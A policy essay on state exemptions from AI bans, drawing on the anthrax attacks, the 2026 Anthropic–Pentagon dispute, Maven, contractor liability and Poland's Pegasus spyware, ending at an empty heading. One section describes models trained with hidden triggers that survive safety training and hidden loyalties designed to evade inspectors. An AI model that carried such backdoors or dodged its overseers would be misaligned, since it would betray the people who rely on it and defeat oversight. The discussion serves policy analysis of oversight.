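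If the FBI is right, the attacker was a government employee with lawful access. Confining a capability to the state keeps outsiders away from it but does not protect against someone who has already passed the checks. The checks on Ivins were poor. A panel that reviewed his psychiatric records found that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the information was available "had it been pursued" (Ryan, 2011, *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable*). The panel's chairman had been an FBI consultant during the investigation, so its report adds little to the case against Ivins, but the failure to look at his records matters even if he was innocent.

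The laboratory also kept poor track of its staff and stocks. Gordon and Engelberg (2011) obtained two security reviews from 2002 for *Secret Reports*. One found that a staff database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 people who had left. New staff could handle dangerous pathogens before their background checks were complete. The reviewers saw little chance of detecting the theft of a small sample, because the thief could easily conceal the loss. Such thefts, like thefts of trained AI systems, are harder to detect than thefts of plutonium.

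The Army introduced stricter tracking and regular staff screening in 2003, so secrecy did not prevent reform as it had in the Soviet Union. But the two reviews stayed out of public view for more than nine years, until the journalists obtained them and a lawsuit by the first victim's family was about to make them public. The government later settled that lawsuit for $2.5 million. Civilian officials also gained the power to halt work at the laboratory, which the nuclear Safety Board does not have at weapons plants. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, stopped the laboratory's work with the most dangerous pathogens because of safety failures.

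### Limits of the scientific evidence

Few people outside a small group of laboratories knew how to work with anthrax, so the FBI had to rely on possible suspects for help. Ivins himself supplied samples for the collection that the FBI compared with the letters, and the Justice Department later called some of his samples questionable. A few months after the attacks, he also tested his building for contamination without permission. He found it only in his own work area, cleaned it up and did not report it. The department treated this as a sign of guilt, but it also shows how much the laboratory depended on its scientists to report their own problems.

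The FBI had first pursued Steven Hatfill, another former army researcher, whose name became public in 2002. It eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held Ivins's flask. The government paid him $5.8 million to settle a privacy lawsuit, according to the Washington Post's *Government Asserts Ivins Acted Alone*. The Justice Department said that very few people had access to the flask, but Gordon and Engelberg reported that the FBI had ruled out as many as 419 people with access to it or to samples Ivins had shared. Some of them worked at outside laboratories, so the state did not have sole access to this anthrax.

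A committee of independent scientists reviewed the laboratory evidence at the FBI's request. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the source, but the link was "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department, and the data did not rule out other sources. The committee took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

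According to Arab News, the FBI replied that the whole investigation, not just the science, had decided the case. That is partly fair, since the committee did not examine the e-mails, interviews or laboratory hours. But investigators had used the genetic link to narrow their list of suspects, so a weaker link makes it less certain that they were right to rule out everyone else.

Secrecy also limited the committee's review. The committee did not see classified material, and the FBI never gave it a written set of scientific conclusions. After a security review of the committee's draft, the FBI supplied 641 more pages, including information about an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Tests there had given inconsistent results, and the committee asked for a fuller review including the classified files. American scientists could publish their doubts about the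 official account, which Soviet scientists could not safely do in 1979, but they lacked access to some of the evidence needed to resolve those doubts.

### Would private laboratories have been worse?

Neither case shows that private laboratories would have been safer. Wider access might have produced more disasters by giving more people the chance to make a mistake or steal a sample. One of the 2002 security reviews cited a study that found 11 cases in which terrorists or other non-state groups had obtained biological agents from legitimate collections. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately made 751 people ill with bacteria that the commune's medical laboratory had bought from a commercial supplier. Army auditors found that contractors' laboratories had limited regulation and did not screen the people who worked with anthrax.

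Private laboratories mostly work on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, and would have had no lawful customer for the weapons the Soviet military wanted. Restricting the field to the state did not prevent the most dangerous work in the Soviet Union, because the state wanted it done. This point applies poorly to AI, since companies and governments want many of the same systems.

A proper comparison would need accident and theft rates for state and private laboratories doing similar work, adjusted for the number of people with access and years of operation. It would also need an estimate of how many incidents each kind of owner hides. Suppose, with invented figures, that state laboratories have ten accidents and private ones have six over the same amount of work. If the state conceals seven and the companies conceal one, the public record shows three state accidents and five private ones,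 so the private laboratories look more dangerous even though they had fewer accidents.

Outsiders can help reveal hidden accidents. In 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland discovered that supposedly dead anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, was still alive. Dugway had been sending such samples to dozens of laboratories for about a decade, although nobody is known to have fallen ill.

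The best data for comparing accidents at state and other laboratories probably come from the United States. Since 2003, laboratories there that hold the most dangerous pathogens have had to report thefts, losses and releases to the federal government, whether they belong to a public agency, a university or a company. Those reports could show which owners have more small accidents. They would be much less useful for comparing the risk of disasters on the scale of Sverdlovsk, which are too rare to give a reliable rate, and a secret weapons programme would not file reports.

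## Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon: private companies as the state's builders

A government that exempted itself from a ban on autonomous general AI would probably still hire companies to build it. General Electric and Dow ran nuclear weapons plants for the Atomic Energy Commission, but the government owned the plants and the plutonium. Today private companies own the leading AI models and employ most of the people who know how to train them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American laboratories will stay private but come to resemble defence contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and priority for the government in a crisis. A full takeover would raise constitutional, compensation and liability questions that would take a long time to settle.

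The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since a 2025 executive order) already depends on private companies for AI. In 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on two limits on the use of its AI model, Claude. It also began turning Maven, a military AI system built by the data analysis company Palantir, into a permanent programme.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

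American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer.

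Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it would have had to learn of any breach from someone else, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

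In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

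### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term.

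Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems. Alternatively, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that together the threats portrayed Anthropic as both dangerous to national security and indispensable to it.

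The government did not use the Defense Production Act, and it is unclear whether the Act would have let it override Anthropic's limits. Under the Act, the government can put its orders ahead of a company's other work, and wilful refusal can lead to a year in prison. Because Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract, the government could have argued that it only wanted the same product on different terms. But Claude is also trained to refuse some requests. An order to retrain it would have required Anthropic to make a product it did not already make, and no court has decided whether the Act allows this.

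Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request on 26 February. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access requested. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement.

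The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The memo was by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the other laboratories accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. Under OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but they will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose"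 in April, along with a statement that neither side intended the models for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's protections were "safety theater". His criticism is fair on weapons, because the protection depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes for itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place whatever the directive said. But OpenAI kept its models on cloud servers, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff, so it may be better placed than Anthropic was to notice a breach.

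Some employees disagreed with their employers' readiness to step in. The court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google signed in a personal capacity.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

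| | Older procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation set aside; appeals possible | Designation in force; Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided |

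In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. She found no good reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. The Pentagon had worked under the two limits for two years and had raised no security concern until the dispute became public. By the time of her ruling, its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI "black box" and were relying on its distrust of the company. She also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier.

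The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It called the harm to Anthropic "relatively contained" and did not want judges to manage military procurement during an active conflict. In September the majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive. The law covers "manipulating" a system so as to "deny" its function, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges read "manipulate" as skilful control and "deny" as declining to allow something. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks this reading turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce contractors.

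The majority was more convincing on the technology. Anthropic had said it had no "kill switch" for models already installed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, that Anthropic shapes each one through training, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also read the evidence differently from Judge Lin, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI.

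Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The distinction between open refusal and hidden sabotage also matters for oversight. If the law treats them as the same risk, a company with doubts about a military use has less reason to voice them.

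On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three other major cases.

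The remaining designation also affects companies that are not in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. Some of the government still wanted those products, and the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model, in the spring. The Cairo Review describes reports that the agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

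### Who directs Maven

Google had refused a similar role in 2018. About 4,000 of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google did not renew its contract. The employees ended Google's involvement, but the project continued because the Pentagon could hire other companies, and Palantir took on much of the work.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence so that commanders can follow a battle, choose targets and direct forces. It is closer to tool AI than to autonomous general AI, since people are supposed to make the decisions. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users in the US military, and NATO had bought a version. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make it a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's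 long-term budget. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that use and spending have surged this year, largely because of that directive.

Palantir also supplied Claude to the military, which put a second company between Anthropic and the people using its model. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael cited an executive's questions about an operation as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Other suppliers will be slower to ask about operations if asking can lose them the Pentagon's trust.

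In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. The technology did not change with the name. The office said that its existing programmes would continue, and *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. A law that defines superintelligence by what a system can do would not cover Maven merely because the office was renamed.

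The office has become harder to follow since the change. Its website used to list a range of officials but now names only the head and the principal deputy. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who directs Maven. An anonymous source told her that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

Reorganisations often leave gaps like this for a while, and members of Congress may know more than the public. But Maven's director is an obvious person for a legislator or journalist to question after a mistaken strike. The Pentagon withheld the name even though Maven's existence is public and the office had previously published more about its staff. With a secret programme to build autonomous general AI, the public would have much less information to start from.

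### What shields a contractor

A company that harms people with an ordinary product can expect lawsuits, awkward disclosures and higher insurance premiums. American law weakens each of these when the customer is the state.

The first obstacle is a lack of information. Employees who reveal classified work can go to prison. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, applies to federal agencies but not to companies. If a company gives an agency its test results, the agency can often withhold them under an exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the government need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm to use this exemption. The results of an AI laboratory's safety tests could therefore stay private even if nobody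 had classified them.

Contractors also have a special defence against claims for faulty equipment. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, which made it useless against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

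- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment matched them
- the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

The last condition gives companies a good reason to report problems, at least to their customer. The first two would be hard for an AI company to meet, because nobody can yet specify everything a trained model will do as precisely as an engineer can specify which way a hatch opens. A contractor would probably argue that the government had approved its training plan and test results, and a court would have to decide whether those were precise enough.

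Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the executive change defence contracts in ways that ordinary procurement rules would not allow. Agencies use it to promise to cover contractors' losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" that insurance does not cover. The promise can be open-ended, though it usually excludes wilful misconduct by the company's senior managers. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from liability for damage that results from obeying an order under the Act. So if Hegseth had used the Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude for a use it considered unsafe, Anthropic might have escaped liability for the result.

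The government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and three widows of civilian engineers asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. The family of one victim found a declassified copy in 2000. It contained a good deal about poor engine maintenance and little about the secret equipment.

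Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, but it can do so in a lawsuit against a company. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for helping to plan the flights on which the CIA sent them to be tortured. The government intervened before the company had answered the complaint, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five.

Suppose an AI system built by a contractor escaped from a secret programme and shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital would first have to find out where the system came from. If it sued the company, the government could claim the design was a state secret, and the company could say it had followed approved specifications. If the hospital won anyway, the taxpayer might cover the damages. Suing the government would also be difficult, because the government has kept much of its immunity for decisions involving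 policy judgement.

Without these protections, companies might refuse dangerous work that the country needs, or charge far more for it. But liability, one of the main deterrents in Aguirre's plan, would do little to restrain a contractor that the state had agreed to protect. In Europe, contractors building systems solely for military use also fall outside the AI Act.

### When the state is the only lawful customer

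The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which the company reported in February 2026 was running at about $14 billion a year. The blacklisting was a bigger threat. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic feared that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the measures.

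A ban on private work would make it far more expensive for a company to refuse the state. If only the state could lawfully buy autonomous general AI, a company that specialised in it would lose its only lawful customer for that technology by refusing. The company could still sell tool AI, so its loss would depend on which systems the ban covered. If the Sanders and Casar bill outlaws today's leading models, as Reason argues, companies like Anthropic would have little of value to sell to anyone else.

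Both courts dealt with a government that had done more than choose another supplier. Judge Lin could allow the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and still forbid it to punish Anthropic, because a company with other customers survives the loss of one. If the government were the only lawful customer, its decision not to buy would do as much damage as a punishment. It could let a contract or licence expire without using a supply chain law, making a public announcement or writing a hostile memo, which would give a judge much less to examine.

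Employees would be in a similar position. An engineer who left one laboratory over a military project could join another contractor, but that contractor would serve the same customer, so refusing to work for that customer would mean leaving the field.

The state would also depend on its builders. Even in 2026, when several laboratories were competing for its business, the Pentagon allowed up to six months to replace Claude. If the state relied on one company, that company could stop the programme by refusing to work. It could also ask for higher prices, wider immunity or a say in policy, and the state would find it hard to say no. If five licensed companies each supplied a fifth of the programme's capacity, the state could lose one and keep 80%.

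Keeping a copy of the model would help the state only for a while, since it would still need someone to train the next model. The state could depend less on any one company by employing people who can train such systems or by licensing several builders. But more builders would bring back some of the accident risk the ban was meant to reduce.

Open conflict between a sole customer and a sole supplier would hurt both, so they would usually have good reason to cooperate. Their cooperation would give outsiders little reassurance, because the company would want to keep its licence, the agency would want to keep its programme, and neither would gain from publicising an accident. A sole licensed builder would also have no domestic rival to point out its failures.

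### Secret loyalties in a contractor's model

The Pentagon's fear of hidden behaviour in AI models is reasonable, even though Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned any. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that the company could secretly alter a model before delivery so that it followed Anthropic's "moral and policy judgments". At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same concern applies to every laboratory, including those that accepted all lawful uses of their models. A company that meant to plant a secret loyalty would have no reason to draw attention to itself by arguing over the contract.

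Testing before delivery may not reveal a backdoor in a military AI system. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from the largest models. A military system that seemed loyal could similarly misbehave only after an unusual signal, such as a particular phrase or an order from a particular person, and testers who didn't know the signal would probably never send it.

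Inspectors do better with more access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. An overseer of an exempt programme would therefore need the contractor's training data and the model itself, which the company would consider its most valuable trade secrets. Even this access might not be enough if the company knew how inspectors worked and designed a hidden loyalty to escape them.

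Having few builders would make the problem worse. If every ministry and military command used one company's models, a single hidden loyalty could affect all of them. Models from several companies could monitor one another, but that works only if nobody has tampered with most of them in the same way.

A president planning a self-coup could ask a contractor for a system loyal enough to obey him even after a court had ruled against him. A promise to allow "all lawful uses" would give the company grounds to refuse, since this use would be unlawful. But the company would be refusing the only customer it was allowed to have, and its engineers might be unable to explain why in public without revealing classified information.

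### Is a company's refusal a democratic check?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military, and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". The serious argument behind this is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who misuses AI, but not Amodei. People who like Anthropic's two limits might also dislike the next company's. A firm with large sales in China, for instance, might refuse to let its models help defend Taiwan. If the law permits too much surveillance, Congress can change it, and until then a contractor's views should not decide what the armed forces may do.

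Michael also raised a practical objection, saying that Anthropic had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call the company for permission when it needed an exception. A commander under missile attack should not have to wait for a software supplier's permission. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two limits.

The case for Anthropic starts with who decides what is lawful. Executive branch lawyers usually decide first, sometimes in secret, as they did before the strike on Anwar al-Awlaki. Federal agencies have bought location data on Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people. Congress has never voted to approve that, so a company that declines to help is not overruling elected legislators. The government can still hire another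 company, build its own system or ask Congress for a law. The maker of a product may also know best when it isn't reliable enough for a given use.

The second argument is stronger as long as the government has other suppliers, which it did in 2026. Anthropic stated its terms openly, offered to help the government switch, and had no means of stopping a military operation. Its refusal gave the public and Congress a chance to debate the two uses, and several bills followed. The refusal did not prevent either use, because other laboratories had signed on broader terms.

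If the only licensed builder refused, the state could not go elsewhere, and the company's private judgement could become a veto over public policy. Hegseth's objection would then be much harder to answer. The company would also have the most to lose by refusing, so it would probably refuse less often, and it might not refuse in the cases where the public would most want it to. Congress could avoid relying on the company's willingness to refuse by writing limits such as Anthropic's into the law that creates the exemption. An engineer told to break those limits could then refuse on the authority of elected legislators rather than a chief executive.

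## Pegasus and AI monitoring: state-only tools used against political opponents

Pegasus is spyware that takes over a phone. Its operator can read messages, including encrypted ones, copy stored files, and switch on the microphone and camera. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes it, says it sells only to government agencies vetted by Israel's Defense Ministry, for use against terrorists and criminals, according to The Independent's *AP Exclusive* (2021). This policy works much like a ban with a government exemption, since it shuts out private buyers and lets states decide how to use the tool. The Polish government's use of Pegasus is documented in unusual detail because the ruling party lost power in 2023 and its successors opened the files.

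### How Poland bought it

In 2017, while the Law and Justice party (PiS) governed Poland, the country's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus through a Warsaw company for 25 million zloty. The money came from the Justice Fund, which exists to help victims of crime, although by law only the state budget may finance the bureau. A parliamentary committee had approved the change to the fund's spending plan, and its members later said nobody had mentioned spyware, according to the European Parliament's *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023).

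Polish state auditors found the invoice for Pegasus in 2018 and reported it. Years later, the official responsible for financial discipline closed the case on the grounds that the purchase had done little social harm, according to the European Parliament's *Mission report following the delegation to Warsaw, Poland* (2022). Until January 2022, the Polish government denied having Pegasus.

Magdalena Sroka, who later chaired a parliamentary commission on Pegasus, said that several Polish services at first refused to use the software because they thought it was unsafe. The police concluded in 2017 that Polish law gave them no basis for using it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* (2026). The national prosecutor, Bogdan Święczkowski, then wrote an opinion that such software could be lawful under certain conditions. No court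 had yet ruled on the question, as was also true when the American government's memo on Anwar al-Awlaki was written.

### The 2019 election

Krzysztof Brejza ran the campaign of Poland's main opposition party in the 2019 parliamentary election. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that his phone had been hacked with Pegasus 33 times between 26 April and 23 October that year. Amnesty International independently confirmed the hacking, according to PBS's *Amnesty International verifies Polish senator was hacked with Pegasus spyware* (2022). State television broadcast text messages from the phone that had been altered to make it look as if Brejza had set up a group to spread hateful propaganda. A court later ordered the broadcaster to apologise and pay him 200,000 zloty.

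It is much harder to say whether this changed the result. PiS won narrowly. Brejza said the operation had disrupted his campaign, but he did not know how many votes it had lost as a result. International observers called the election essentially free, but they did not know about the hacking. A Polish Senate commission later concluded that the use of Pegasus had made the election unfair.

Poland's justice ministry reported in 2024 that the security services had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The yearly total peaked at 162 in 2021, according to The Record's *Over 500 people targeted by Pegasus spyware in Poland, officials say*. The new minister in charge of the services, Tomasz Siemoniak, accepted that some were legitimate targets, such as terrorism suspects, but said "too many cases" involved people who were merely inconvenient (Notes from Poland's *Almost 600 people targeted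 with Pegasus spyware under former Polish government* (2024)).

By December 2026 prosecutors had granted victim status to 44 people, about 8% of the 578. The true share of improper targets could be higher or lower, since the investigations are still going on. Sroka's commission found no grounds for using Pegasus on a judge, a prosecutor, an opposition mayor or Brejza. Even if a government used such a tool properly nine times out of ten, the improper uses could still weaken the few people most able to expose it or vote it out.

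### Why court approval did not prevent it

Polish law required a court to approve this surveillance, and Siemoniak said in 2024 that courts had done so in every case investigated by then. According to the European Parliament inquiry, however, this approval involved little scrutiny. Most applications went to one Warsaw court, which received several dozen a day. Judges saw only what the prosecutor chose to send, often a summary that left out the target's name or the suspected crime. A judge who refused an application had to justify the refusal in writing, and it could be appealed. Agencies also knew which judge was on call at night and at weekends, so they could wait for a friendly one.

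Polish judges told the inquiry that agencies did not disclose in their applications whether they planned to use Pegasus. An ordinary wiretap records only future calls, while Pegasus can copy years of old messages, so a judge who approved three months of surveillance might unknowingly have allowed an agency to read a person's whole archive.

Sroka says officials also manipulated the facts in their applications. In June 2026 prosecutors charged three CBA officers with spying on a lawyer without court consent and hiding it in the paperwork (Zielińska 2026, *Szpiegowali adwokata Pegasusem bez zgody sądu i ukrywali to w dokumentach*). The officers deny guilt. If the charge is true, the agency bypassed the court in that case, so a better-informed judge would not have helped.

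Parliament did little to make up for weak courts. The committee that oversees the security services used to rotate its chair between government and opposition, but PiS ended the practice and installed its own chair. The opposition-controlled Senate started an inquiry, but its committee could not compel anyone to testify.

### National security as a reason to say nothing

The European Parliament's committee of inquiry, which ran from 2022 to 2023, had similar trouble. It asked governments across the EU what spyware they had bought and how they used it, and most gave little or no useful information. Some refused to comment because the EU treaty leaves national security to each country. The committee replied that merely mentioning national security cannot justify restricting people's rights. It also found that many governments had kept the cost of spyware out of their regular budgets, where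 legislators might have seen it.

The inquiry wanted a common definition of national security, according to the European Parliament's *Spyware* press release. Parliament adopted its recommendation by 411 votes to 97 but could not force governments to follow it. The AI Act excludes national security uses without defining the term, so a government could also answer questions about an exempt AI programme by citing national security.

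### What happened after the government changed

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, and parliament set up Sroka's commission two months later. It heard 77 witnesses and produced a 700-page report, according to naTemat.pl's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?*. By December 2026 there were nine suspects, including former heads of the CBA, the police and two intelligence agencies. Prosecutors had indicted one politician, the former deputy justice minister Michał Woś.

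The charges are narrower than the political accusations. Prosecutors accuse the two former intelligence chiefs of using Pegasus without the required security accreditation, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026). Both deny wrongdoing, and a conviction would not prove that they spied on anyone for political reasons. PiS politicians call the investigations revenge. Tusk's government does benefit from them, and his recent claim that PiS tapped his phone needs evidence beyond his word. But Citizen Lab and the state auditors gathered their evidence while PiS was still in power.

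Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister at the time of the purchase, left for Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government gave him asylum. After Orbán lost power in 2026, Ziobro moved to the United States, and Poland has asked for his extradition, according to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026).

Similar evidence emerged in El Salvador, but the government did not change. In January 2022, Citizen Lab and the rights group Access Now reported that someone had used Pegasus on 35 journalists and activists there, many of them from the news site El Faro. President Nayib Bukele's office denied being an NSO client and said officials might have been hacked too, according to the University of Toronto's *Spyware investigations involving U of T’s Citizen Lab reveal targets*. Citizen Lab did not prove who had ordered the hacking. El Faro's journalists sued NSO in a California court.

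Poland's inquiries depended on PiS losing an election and handing over the files. If a more powerful tool had kept PiS in office, the public might know only what Citizen Lab, the auditors and a few journalists found.

### The supplier kept control too

The Polish state did not fully control its own tool. Poland's domestic intelligence agency found that the manufacturer had kept exclusive control of the server that infected phones. *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the CBA also lacked passwords for many administrator accounts. NSO had the technical means to see the collected data, but prosecutors have not said whether it looked. The Polish findings are hard to reconcile with NSO's 2021 statement that it "does not and cannot know" whom its customers target.

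This arrangement weakened the secrecy of Polish investigations and did little to protect Polish citizens. NSO told the European Parliament that it investigates misuse only after reports from whistleblowers or the media. A contractor with access to an exempt AI programme might likewise see an abuse and have no duty to report it.

### Did Pegasus stop serious crime?

The former Polish government says Pegasus helped it fight crime and protect the country, and Siemoniak's remarks partly support this. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that European investigators had used Pegasus to stop terrorist plots and break up a child-abuse ring, and that Mexico had used it to help catch the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Encrypted phones are an obstacle for the police, so a complete ban on such tools would make some crimes harder to investigate.

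The public evidence is too thin to show how large that loss would be. Nobody has published a list of Polish cases solved with Pegasus, or shown which ones the police could have solved without it. Piotr Pogonowski, one of the charged intelligence chiefs, pointed out that no shopping centres burned and no railway lines were blown up in his time. But Russia has since stepped up sabotage across Europe, so the comparison is weak evidence of Pegasus's value. According to Sroka, the system could not be used against Russia, which limited its value for counter-intelligence.

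Success against terrorists does not explain the use of Pegasus against Brejza. The government could have kept the tool for serious crime while a properly informed court refused the political cases.

### AI monitoring of visa holders in the United States

In March 2025 Axios reported on "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Later that month immigration agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an opinion article criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. They held her for six weeks before a judge ordered her release.

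Two academic associations sued over the wider policy. After a trial in Massachusetts, Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The administration had denied that any such policy existed.

The trial also showed that people still did much of the work. A senior immigration official testified that his agency had assembled a team of analysts to review about 5,000 names. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. The team wrote reports on more than 100 people. The court found that the government punished speech, but the ruling does not show that AI chose the targets.

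In a lawsuit in October 2025, three labour unions alleged that the government was using AI to monitor the online speech of visa holders and permanent residents on a huge scale, and that some of their members had deleted posts or stopped speaking publicly as a result. Even if the software reads very few posts, people may keep quiet because they believe it reads them all.

### AI monitoring by China

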